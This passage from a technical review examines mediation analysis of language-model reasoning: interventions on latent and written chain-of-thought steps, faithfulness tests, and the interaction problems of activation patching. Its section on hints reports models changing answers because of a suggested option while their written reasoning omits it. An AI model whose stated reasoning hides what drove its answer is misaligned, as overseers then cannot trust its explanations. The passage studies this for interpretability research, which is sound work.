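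Later steps may still be useful even though swaps at those steps fail. In a further test, Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading any of the hidden steps or the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. They then reopened one position at a time.

| Only open position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Marker before the steps | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 87% |
| Step 2 | 97% |
| Step 3 | 94% |
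| Step 4 | 80% |
| Step 5 | 47% |
| Step 6 | 28% |

Step 4 is therefore sufficient for most problems, even though a swap's influence has largely faded by that point. Late swaps probably have less influence because they leave the old value intact at earlier steps, where the answer position can still read it. A swap at the first marker succeeds because the new value passes into all the later steps, even though the answer position hardly reads the marker directly. Swapping every step from a chosen point onwards, and then every step up to that point, would separate a step's position in the sequence from its usefulness. Redundant copies of a value could also explain why the carry swaps failed in Olmo 3.

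In problems with four or more updates, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were decodable, even when there were 31 updates. The arithmetic partly explains this. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 7 and 12 into 21, so later steps cannot depend on which of the two came before. Only 20 of the multipliers from 1 to 49 share no factor with 50 and therefore keep all values distinct. The chance that the last four updates all use such multipliers is (20/49)⁴, or 2.8 per cent, so the model often needs only limited information about the early steps.

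When the divisor was a prime number such as 41, every update kept all values distinct. Accuracy then fell sharply, and the late intermediate results could no longer be decoded. To test whether a model carries out every step, an analyst should therefore choose a task in which every step affects the answer.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on more natural problems. The study used Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, each with six hidden steps. It set one step at a time to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, several models changed 10 to 20 per cent of their answers or more. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10 per cent. In several cases, zeroing the middle steps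 changed the most answers. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models built on the same base.

These results show that the steps differ in importance, but not what information they hold. Zero may be an unusual input that causes damage by itself, and the count includes wrong answers that became right. The low rates are also consistent with redundancy between steps.

The researchers also stopped the hidden reasoning early and asked for an answer. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved often kept rising up to the sixth step. However, they counted a problem as solved once the correct answer had appeared, even if a later step gave a wrong one, so this share can never fall. If each step had an independent 10 per cent chance of giving the right answer, the share would reach 47 per cent by the sixth step without any progress in the reasoning. Accuracy at each step would be more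 informative.

Li, Bai and colleagues changed one step and measured the shift in the answer probabilities read from each later step. In models that write out their reasoning, a change mostly affected neighbouring steps. In the hidden-vector models, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early step straight to the last. This agrees with the direct reading of early steps in the small CODI models. Identifying which values pass between steps in the larger models would require swaps between problems whose intermediate results are known.

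## Treating written reasoning steps as the mediator

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text itself can serve as the mediator. An analyst can edit this text without access to the model's activations, as long as the interface lets them supply the start of the model's reply. They also don't need to search for the intermediate result, because it appears in the text as an ordinary number.

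### The graph and three interventions

The causal graph has three variables: the question X, the reasoning text R and the answer Y. One path runs from X through R to Y. A direct arrow also connects X to Y, because the model can still attend to the question while it writes the answer.

Suppose the question is "A baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 9 rolls. How many are left?" The model writes "4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked", and the analyst then asks for the answer, which should be 24 − 9 = 15. With 5 trays, the written step would be "5 × 6 = 30 rolls baked" and the answer would be 21. The analyst can change only the question, change only the written step, or edit a single number in that step.

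| Intervention | Question | Text | Answer if the model uses the text | Answer if it recalculates from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 trays | 4 × 6 = 24 | 15 | 15 |
| Change the question | 5 trays | 4 × 6 = 24 | 15 | 21 |
| Change the text | 4 trays | 5 × 6 = 30 | 21 | 15 |
| Edit one number | 4 trays | 4 × 6 = 26 | 17 | 15 |

To estimate the effects, the analyst also needs the ordinary run on the question with 5 trays. Let the outcome be the probability that the model answers 21, with these invented values:

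| | Text for 4 trays | Text for 5 trays |
|---|---|---|
| Question with 4 trays | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Question with 5 trays | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The total effect is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96. The pure direct effect is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, the pure indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69, and the interaction is the remaining 0.08. Most of the question's effect therefore passes through the text.

Suppose one number in the written reasoning is edited so that a step reads "4 × 6 = 26". Neither question would normally lead to that step, so this run does not fit any of the four cells. It can show that the text affects the answer, but not how much of the question's effect passes through the text.

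Models often generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce many different texts. The analyst should either sample several texts for each question and average the results, or turn off random sampling.

A direct effect can occur even when the model relies on the text. In the baker example, the text never mentions the 9 rolls sold, so changing 9 to 8 in the question should change the answer from 15 to 16 even if the model relies on the text for everything it contains. The analyst should therefore change only the parts of the question that the text already covers.

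### When the text already contains the answer

If the text went on to "24 − 9 = 15 rolls left", the model could copy the 15. It would then answer 15 even when the question had 5 trays. The direct effect would be close to zero, and nearly all of the total effect would appear to pass through the reasoning. But a model that guessed 15 and then made up working to match would produce the same figures.

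The usual remedy is to truncate the text before it states the answer, but the estimate depends on where the text is truncated. The next table gives invented probabilities that the model answers 21 when the question has 5 trays and the text comes from the run with 4 trays.

| Text kept | Probability of 21 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| "4 × 6" | 0.45 |
| "4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked" | 0.20 |
| "4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked. 24 − 9 =" | 0.04 |
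| "4 × 6 = 24 rolls baked. 24 − 9 = 15" | 0.00 |

The fourth text does not contain the answer, but the model needs only one subtraction to finish and no longer needs the question. A small direct effect here is almost as uninformative as one measured after the 15. Analysts should therefore report the effect at several cut points.

Two controls can measure the copying. The first inserts only "There are 15 rolls left", without any working. If this sentence shifts the answer as much as the full text does, the working has no measurable effect of its own. The second keeps the working and changes only the last number, so that the text ends with "24 − 9 = 13", and a model that then answers 13 is copying.

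### Early estimates on word problems

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, made one of the first attempts to estimate direct and indirect effects for written reasoning. They used 300 problems from GSM8K, 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that each require several facts, and 175 questions about cause and effect. GPT-4 wrote an altered version of each question. For example, it changed "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune instead, which reverses the answer. The researchers then removed poor alterations by hand.

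The indirect effect was the loss of accuracy when the model kept the original question but received the reasoning text for the altered one. The direct effect was the loss when the question was altered and the reasoning text stayed the same. These are the pure effects with their signs reversed, because accuracy falls when the intervention works.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy with its own text | Indirect effect (points) | Direct effect (points) |
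|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |

On the maths problems, ChatGPT lost about 80 per cent of its correct answers when given the wrong text, while GPT-4 lost only 26 per cent. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and then wrote correct ones. The experiment therefore did not really hold the mediator fixed, because GPT-4's final answer followed both the researchers' steps and its own.

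If the model switched to the exact answer that the inserted text implies, that would be better evidence of mediation than a loss of accuracy, which confusion alone could cause. The same is true in the tests of hidden intermediate results.

Paul and colleagues also found that the indirect effect was smaller on longer problems. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step problems. They interpret this drop as less faithful reasoning. But the indirect effect cannot exceed the model's accuracy on the original problems, and accuracy usually falls as problems get longer. If accuracy fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the wrong text would turn about three quarters of the model's correct answers into wrong ones at both lengths.

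For a second set of estimates, which mostly covered smaller models, GPT-4 wrote all the reasoning texts. The paper calls these effects "controlled", but they are not controlled direct effects in Pearl's sense. In one case, ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA fell from 15.3 points with its own texts to 2.6 with GPT-4's. Estimates based on another model's texts may therefore be weak evidence of how a model uses its own.

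### Edits with only one right consequence

Two reasoning texts usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference the model responded to. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer, so that each edit to the structure leads to exactly one correct answer.

In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked "true". If seven items are marked "true", changing one to "false" should lower the grade from 7 to 6. In another task, the model traces a short program line by line and then gives the program's output. If the program sets y to x + 1 and returns y × 2, an input of 3 gives y = 4 and an output of 8. Changing the trace to y = 7 should change the output to 14. In the other two tasks, the model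 checks claims against a list of yes-or-no questions and statements against a table.

The researchers placed the edited structure at the start of the model's reply and let the model add only the final answer, so unlike GPT-4 in the earlier study, it could not write a correction. They tested twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of cases in which the answer matched the structure.

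| Task | Model's own structure | Edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Tracing programs | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues treat the gap between the first and last columns as evidence that models ignore edits. But the last column counts only cases where the model succeeds both before and after the edit, so it would normally be lower even if models followed edited structures as reliably as their own. The largest model, Qwen 3 235B, matched the structure in 83 per cent of chemistry cases before the edit and 83 per cent after it. If its errors were independent, it would succeed both times in 69 per cent of cases. It did so in 70 per cent, so its 13-point gap is not evidence that it ignored the edits.

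Comparing the first two columns is more informative. Editing made little difference in chemistry, reduced agreement for claims and programs, and increased it for tables.

Programs provide the clearest evidence that models can bypass the written trace. From the smallest Qwen 3 model to the largest, agreement with the model's own trace rose from 26 to 74 per cent, while agreement with an edited trace fell from 26 to 17 per cent. The program was still in the prompt, and a more capable model is better able to work out the program's output directly.

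In a further experiment, eight models passed the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, and the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that many of the original failures came from difficulty in applying the rule, although for programs they attribute the failures to a bypass. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation for the model and ensures that the question can affect the answer only through what the model passes on. The result is more useful as a practical reason to have a program calculate any decision that has to depend on a checklist.

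### Edits that look like mistakes

An edited trace with y = 7 contradicts the program, which sets y to 4. A model that still answers 8 fails the test even though its output is correct. Low agreement between a model's answers and the edited traces may therefore reflect good error detection.

Somov and colleagues found some evidence that this is not the full explanation. When a model's own structure was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one. If models rejected edits only because the edits looked wrong, they should have followed these corrections more often than edits that introduced errors, but in general they followed them less often. The comparison is imperfect, though, because only problems on which the model had made a mistake received corrections, and those problems were probably harder.

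One possible remedy is to tell the model that someone may have edited the structure and that the structure takes priority over the question. For Qwen 3 8B, the strongest version of this instruction raised the share of cases in which the answer agreed with the structure both before and after the edit from 52 to 63 per cent in chemistry, but lowered it from 31 to 21 per cent for claims. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited structure raised the chemistry figure to 73 per cent and left the claims figure at 29 per cent. Because training changes the model, these results cannot show how the original model used its text.

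Another remedy is to delete the information in the question that the reasoning text has already used. The baker's question could become "A baker makes some trays of rolls and sells 9 rolls", followed by either "24 rolls baked" or "30 rolls baked", neither of which contradicts it. But the deletion also removes part of the direct path from the question to the answer, so the test shows whether the model can use the text, not whether it would use it when given the full question.

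The analyst can also let the model continue writing after the edit and sort the replies. With "4 × 6 = 26" in the text, there are three main possibilities:

- The model answers 17 without comment, which suggests that it used the edited number.
- It points out that 4 × 6 is 24 and answers 15. It has evidently processed the step, but has not based its answer on it.
- It answers 15 without comment, which suggests a bypass.

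A count of changed answers would treat the second and third replies as the same.

### Whether the answer is settled before the writing begins

If a model works out the answer while reading the question, the reasoning it then writes may only present that answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to look for such early answers. A typical problem gave the equations A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asked for A. In its written reasoning, the model copied both equations, worked out that B is 5, then returned to the equation for A and substituted 5 to get 6. All values were single digits. The researchers trained a separate probe for every token and layer on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000.

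Before Qwen 2.5 7B began writing, the best probe predicted B with 50.5 per cent accuracy and A with 17.9 per cent. Once the model was writing, probes predicted both with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Results were similar in eight other models, where accuracy for A before writing was 18 to 26 per cent. Before writing, the models had apparently made some progress on the intermediate result, B, but little on the final one, A.

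Despite these figures, the models may have been able to find the answer in advance. *All for One* showed that Llama 3 8B can add three numbers in a single step. Models may delay the calculation when the examples in the prompt lead them to write it out, or they may store an early result in a form that a linear probe misses.

Kudo and colleagues then used patching to find which part of the text the answer depends on. They fixed the text up to the token they were studying and replaced the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from another problem. Patches in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while patches in the question had little effect. A number depended mainly on its own equation and on the most recent equation that contained the necessary information.

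They conclude that the text faithfully reflects the computation. However, when the model reaches the last "A =", it has just written "A = 1 + 5", so only one addition remains. As in the fourth row of the baker's cut-point table, the text contains everything needed for the answer. Similarly, patching "B = 2 + 3" in the question hardly affected the intermediate result, 5, in Qwen's text, but the text had just repeated "B = 2 + 3". The experiment shows that the model reads the operands from recent text when they are there. A harder test would use reasoning that does not repeat the operands, so that the model has to rely on either a written result or its own calculation from the question.

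### When the intervention changes how the model works

An intervention can also make the model start using a different method, as in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026). Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas ran each of 1,319 GSM8K problems twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the activation of a single token in the written reasoning to the last token of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer.

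Without the patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7 per cent of the problems when it gave only the answer and 84.6 per cent when it reasoned in writing. By patching, the researchers "recovered" the correct answer for 99.5 per cent of problems, including nearly all of those the model had got wrong when it reasoned in writing.

The 99.5 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a problem counts as a success if any one of its patches succeeds. With 150 reasoning tokens and 16 layers to choose from, a problem would have 2,400 possible patches. If each had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99 per cent of problems. The average success rate of individual patches is more informative. In Llama, it ranged from 18 per cent in the weakest layer to 33 per cent in the strongest, well above the 8.7 per cent without a patch.

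What the model wrote after the patch suggests where much of this improvement came from:

| Output after the patch | Share with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mainly equations | 51.8% |
| One short step of reasoning | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 10.8% |

The patch worked best when it made the model reason in writing again, despite the instruction not to. When the patched model gave only an answer, it did little better than without the patch. When the model could write at length, patching the best single location in the first quarter of the reasoning recovered 71 to 80 per cent of problems, while no single location in the later quarters recovered more than 24 per cent. Early tokens come before most of the calculation, so their activations may carry a tendency to work step by step more than they carry the solution.

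Mehrafarin and colleagues ruled out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. They replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, and only 20.7 per cent of those patches still worked. But a random vector carries neither the solution nor a tendency to reason in writing, so this control doesn't show which of the two made the patches work. A better control would insert an activation from the reasoning on a different problem. If this improved accuracy just as much, the patch would be changing the model's method rather than supplying the solution.

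Interventions on text need similar controls. An analyst can replace the reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps every number, or with another text the same model wrote for the same question, containing the same partial results. Any change in the answer then measures the effect of the replacement itself. If paraphrasing changes 10 per cent of answers and editing a number changes 12 per cent, the edited content accounts for very little of the change.

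### Steps with little influence

The reasoning as a whole may affect the model's answer even if many of its steps do not. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of individual steps in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* by making small random changes to the numbers in them. After each step, they prompted the model to answer immediately and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with its full reasoning.

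They tested every step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second test can reveal a step that looks unnecessary only because an earlier one contains the same information. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed| ).

Suppose the step "24 − 9 = 15" follows "4 × 6 = 24". If the first step is intact, changing the second lowers the probability of 15 from 0.98 to 0.94, an effect of 0.04. If the first step is changed to "4 × 6 = 25", changing the second lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10, an effect of 0.70. The second step's score is the average of the two effects, (0.04 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.37.

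Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of 0.005 or less "decorative". On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen 3.6 35B's reasoning steps were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super 120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to verify its own work.

But a low score does not prove that a step is useless. An early step in a hard problem might raise the probability of the final answer eightfold, from 0.001 to 0.008. If the second effect is only 0.001, the score is still just 0.004, and the step counts as decorative. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, as expected if many early steps have this problem. Measuring changes in log probability would help. Asking for the answer immediately also misses any influence a step has on the steps the model writes next. Letting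 the model write the rest of its reasoning afresh would help capture that influence.

As a separate check, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave Nemotron 3 Super the remaining text. The model kept most of its accuracy, which fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps instead. The low-scoring steps were therefore largely unnecessary for reading off the answer, though the model may have needed them to write the remaining steps.

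Training the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano on 300 of these shortened texts partly addresses this doubt, because the model then has to write the shorter reasoning itself. The average length of its reasoning on MATH fell by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens (the paper incorrectly reports a 66 per cent reduction), while accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. So the model did not need all of the text it used to write.

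Changing a number may also prompt the model to correct it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton avoids this by leaving the text intact and blocking attention to one statement in every layer. The score is the average shift in the model's predictions over either the final answer or the later statement that shifts most. These experiments used the same Olmo 3 checkpoints as the hidden-carry tests, plus an intermediate one taken after preference training.

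Statements that applied a carry or split a number into its parts scored higher in the two later checkpoints than in the early one. Formatting and repetitions of the problem scored low in all three. In the final checkpoint, statements about carries also scored higher than matched random statements. The written carry therefore influences what the model writes next, although the attempts to control a hidden carry had mostly failed.

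A larger influence did not always come with better answers. The middle checkpoint was about as sensitive to statements about carries as the final one, but without a comparable gain in accuracy. The score does not distinguish helpful influences from harmful ones. It is also a maximum over later statements, so a longer text has more chances to produce a high value. Comparing carry statements with random ones from the same texts is therefore safer than comparing raw scores between checkpoints.

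Dalton also gave each checkpoint the reasoning written by the others. Texts from the final checkpoint led to higher accuracy whichever checkpoint received them, and all three checkpoints did about equally well with the same text. This suggests that the later training improved how the model writes reasoning more than how it uses it. But the checkpoints would also do equally well if they were copying a sum already in the text, so the comparison needs the same cut-point test as the baker's problem.

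### Influences that the text does not mention

Many studies test written reasoning by adding a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its reasoning does not mention the professor, they classify the reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first reproduced this result. On one set of science questions, the professor's opinion led Gemma 3 4B to switch to the suggested answer 1,427 times, and by their count the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in 1,181 of those cases. (The model that did the counting missed many acknowledgements, so the true number is probably lower.)

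They then tested whether such reasoning could still carry the hint's influence by estimating the hint's pure direct and indirect effects on the probability of the suggested answer. For the indirect effect, they gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the text it had written after seeing the hint.

Neither the question nor the text then mentions the hint. If the probability of the suggested answer still rises, the hint must have influenced the answer through the text. For instance, the hint may have led the model to stretch the meaning of a word until the suggested option seemed to fit. In one case, the reasoning treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstacles.

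With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the question's metadata gave away the answer, but smaller when black squares marked the suggested option. One larger model, Qwen 3 32B, had a negative indirect effect with the metadata hint, so its reasoning pushed the answer away from the suggestion.

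The results count against assuming that a text played no part in the decision because it doesn't mention the hint. They are weaker evidence about whether the argument in the text was responsible. Reasoning about a multiple-choice question often ends by naming an option, and a text that ends with "so the answer is B" will raise the probability of B whatever comes before it. Truncating every text just before it first names an option would show how much influence the argument has on its own. The fourth combination, with both the hint and the text it produced, is an ordinary run, so an analyst can also calculate the interaction between them without extra runs.

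Even when there is an indirect effect through the reasoning, the text can be an incomplete account of the decision because it can leave out why the model wrote it. Someone who reads the reasoning to find out what affected the model would not learn about the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that such omissions often come from brevity, because a hint missing from one text may appear in another. When they drew 16 texts for each question, Gemma acknowledged the professor's hint at least once for close to 90 per cent of questions. But an independent 13 per cent chance of acknowledgement in each text would produce that figure, and a user normally sees one text. For the black squares, drawing more texts made little difference in most models.

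## Which assumptions the estimates need, and how interacting routes break them

In medicine and social science, dividing an effect between a mediator and the other routes requires assumptions that researchers often cannot test. Full access to a network removes the need for most of these assumptions. But the routes can still interact, which can make the same component look essential in one patching experiment and useless in another.

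### The assumptions in ordinary science

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) discusses a trial of job-hunting workshops for unemployed people. The organisers randomly assigned 1,249 people to the workshops and 552 to receive a booklet. The researchers expected the workshops to reduce depression, partly by helping people find work. The aim of a mediation analysis here is to estimate how much of the effect on depression passes through finding work.

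To answer this, an investigator needs data on every common cause of any two among the training, finding work and depression. Randomly assigning the training rules out common causes of the training and either of the other two, but it does not randomize who finds work. Good health may help people get a job and protect them from depression. Without a record of health, the investigator will count the protection from good health as an effect of the job.

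The intervention on the mediator must also be well defined. "Giving everyone a job" could mean a permanent post or a week of casual work, and these would probably affect depression differently.

Pure and total effects need a further, cross-world assumption, because they combine two conditions that no one person can experience. The pure direct effect depends on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a trained person who has the employment status they would have had without training. The usual formula is

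average of Y(1, M(0)) = Σₘ [average of Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m).

The formula assumes that a trained person's outcome in a given employment status is unrelated to whether that person would have found work without training. Suppose that half the participants would have found work without training, and that having a job improves their mood by 4 points. The other half would not have found work, and having a job has no effect on their mood. The true average of Y(1, M(0)) is then 2 points. The formula gives 1 point, because it multiplies the average effect of a job, 2 points, by the half of participants who would have one. An experiment that assigned both training and jobs at random would show the average effect and the share who would find work, but not whether the people who would find work are the ones whose mood a job improves.

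A controlled direct effect does not need the cross-world assumption, because it holds employment status at the same value for everyone. Both kinds of effect also need positivity, which means that every kind of person must have some chance of receiving each treatment. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists positivity among its starting assumptions.

### What access to the network removes

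| Requirement | Controlled direct effect | Pure and total effects | With full access to a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured common cause of input and outcome | needed | needed | met, because the analyst sets the prompt |
| No unmeasured common cause of mediator and outcome | needed | needed | met, because the analyst overwrites the mediator |
| No unmeasured common cause of input and mediator | not needed | needed | met, because the analyst sets the prompt |
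| No common cause of mediator and outcome that the input itself changes | not needed | needed | false for nearly every component, but no longer needed |
| Cross-world independence | not needed | needed | no longer needed |
| Well-defined intervention | needed | needed | still needed |

The last requirement depends on the kind of effect. For a controlled effect, the analyst has to choose the exact activation vector to insert. For pure and total effects, the vector comes from the other run, but it may still not represent the quantity the analyst has in mind.

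Mueller and colleagues list three common sources for the replacement value: another prompt with a different answer, an average over many prompts, and zero. Only the first gives a pure or total effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces the average activation, so an ablation that uses it does not correspond to a change of prompt.

Access to the model's activations also allows a simple check of the patching code. Without random sampling, writing an activation back into the run it came from must leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the code has an error.

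Models often sample their written reasoning, so the text can vary randomly. If the mediator is the whole text, cross-world independence then holds by construction, because the random numbers used to sample the reasoning are independent of those used to sample the answer. An analyst can pair texts sampled for one question with the other question and average the results.

### The recanting witness

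The fourth requirement in the table fails when a variable affected by the input influences both the mediator and the outcome. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness. In their example, the HIV drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

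Suppose an investigator asks how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. The investigator must then give pneumonia two values at once, the value it has with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value it has without AZT for its effect on the choice of antibiotics. The name refers to a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem, because headaches affect survival by only one route.

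Avin and colleagues prove that, in general, no set of experiments can answer the question about antibiotics. The following table, adapted from their proof, shows two populations, each with three equally common types of patient.

| Type | Population 1, without AZT → with AZT | Population 2, without AZT → with AZT |
|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia → none | pneumonia → pneumonia |
| B | none → pneumonia | none → pneumonia |
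| C | none → pneumonia | none → none |

In both populations, a third of patients have pneumonia without AZT and two thirds have it with AZT, so trials would give the same results for both. Suppose that doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients who have pneumonia, and that only untreated pneumonia is fatal. If patients take AZT but receive the antibiotics they would have received without it, two thirds of the first population die (types B and C), but only one third of the second (type B).

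Statisticians still face this limit. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a treatment with two mediators in sequence, which gives four paths to the outcome. Ordinary assumptions are not enough to separate the effects along the two paths through the first mediator, because that mediator is the recanting witness.

In a transformer, nearly every component has a recanting witness. The residual stream that enters a layer feeds each attention head and also continues past it. To isolate a head's effect, the analyst must give the head the stream from one prompt and send the stream from the other prompt around it. The routes around a head also include the other heads in its layer and, in models such as Pythia that run attention and the MLP in parallel, that layer's MLP. Written reasoning has the same structure when only its second step is the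 mediator, because the first step influences both the second step and the answer.

An analyst can measure the effects here despite the witness, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues take it as a reason to doubt patching. The witness prevents measurement in a trial, but an analyst can run the same network on both prompts, see both sides of every arrow in the table, and then build the hybrid. However, there are two hybrids, and they can give different effects. Avin and colleagues note that the witness problem does not arise in linear models, and in a linear network the two hybrids would also give the same effect.

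### Interaction as curvature

In the four-cell table, the total indirect effect (5) is the pure indirect effect (2) plus the interaction (3), and adding the pure direct effect (1) gives the total effect (6). Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that these identities hold for any component. They also show that the pure indirect effect is exactly the effect along paths through the component when every bypass carries its old value. The more common procedure puts the corrupted activation into the clean run and measures the total indirect effect, which includes the interaction.

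They then show what determines its size. Let δ_M be the change that the new prompt makes to the component's output and δ_B the change it makes to the bypass. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

The second derivatives measure curvature, meaning how much the slope of the outcome changes as the stream changes. It follows that

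|INT| ≤ (length of δ_M) × (length of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the region).

The interaction is therefore zero if the prompt change leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if everything downstream only adds their contributions.

The formula Y = X + 2M + 3XM reproduces the four-cell table and shows why it matters how far X and M move. A milder change of prompt might move them only part of the way from 0 to 1.

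| Distance moved by X and M | Pure direct effect | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Interaction as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 9% |

The pure effects shrink in proportion to the distance, while the interaction shrinks with its square.

The experiments broadly agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each indirect effect and compared the rankings.

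| Task and change of prompt | Rank correlation in GPT-2 small | In a larger GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, one word from singular to plural | 0.996 | – |
| Name completion, two names exchanged | 0.919 | – |
| Gender bias | 0.603 | – |
| Greater-than, year ending changed to 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (XL) |
| Name completion, all names replaced | 0.509 | 0.15 (medium) |

In six heads studied more closely, the interaction grew roughly linearly as each head's activation moved towards its replacement, as the formula predicts when only one of the two distances changes.

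They also examined 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into network weights. In 99 of these, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs, because Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Researchers use such networks to test circuit-finding methods, so a method can pass tests that involve no substantial interaction.

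### What carries over to operand swaps

The task closest to addition is greater-than, in which the model completes a range of years. The identities and the bound apply to any change to the prompt, including a swap of operands, but the correlations do not transfer to addition.

The number of edited tokens is a poor guide to how far the activations move. Verb agreement and greater-than both alter only one item in the prompt, yet their correlations are 0.996 and 0.513. Changing 25 + 7 to 25 + 9 also alters a single token, but the operands determine the answer, so the change should move many of the activations that matter. Changing both operands should usually move them further. An analyst should expect sizeable interactions and can measure directly how far the activations move in each case.

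The outcome adds curvature of its own. A sum grows steadily with each operand, but the probability of "32" peaks when the sum is 32 and falls on either side. Suppose a component carries only the first operand, and the analyst makes the result-preserving swap from 25 + 7 to 14 + 18. The two hybrids then compute 14 + 7 = 21 and 25 + 18 = 43. With invented values for the log probability of "32", the four runs are:

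| | Component from 25 + 7 | Component from 14 + 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 25 + 7 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Prompt 14 + 18 | −5.1 | −0.1 |

The pure indirect effect is −5, the total indirect effect is +5 and the interaction is 10, although the total effect is zero. The indirect effects have opposite signs because both operands have to come from the same problem, not because the component helps in one direction and harms in the other. A component that carries only the result would leave all four cells at −0.1, so for this kind of swap a large interaction is evidence that the component carries an operand.

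Close swaps reduce interaction but can hide components. If both prompts need the same carry, a component that holds only the carry has the same activation in both, so every effect measured for it is zero, however much the model relies on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found something similar in name completion, where exchanging two names nearly removed the interaction but pushed all four induction heads, one of the groups that help detect a repeated name, out of the top 26 by total indirect effect. One of these heads ranks second when the prompts differ more. This is another reason to use operand swaps of different sizes.

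### One head, two rankings

The name-completion experiments show how much the rankings can differ. Given a prompt such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should answer "Ann". An earlier study had mapped a circuit of 26 heads for this task, partly by removing heads in groups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could compare their measurements with the heads' known roles. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the second prompt in each pair had three different names so that none was repeated. The outcome was the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name.

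| Head | Role in the circuit | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the correct name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | copies the correct name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | steers other heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
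| L5H5 | helps to detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

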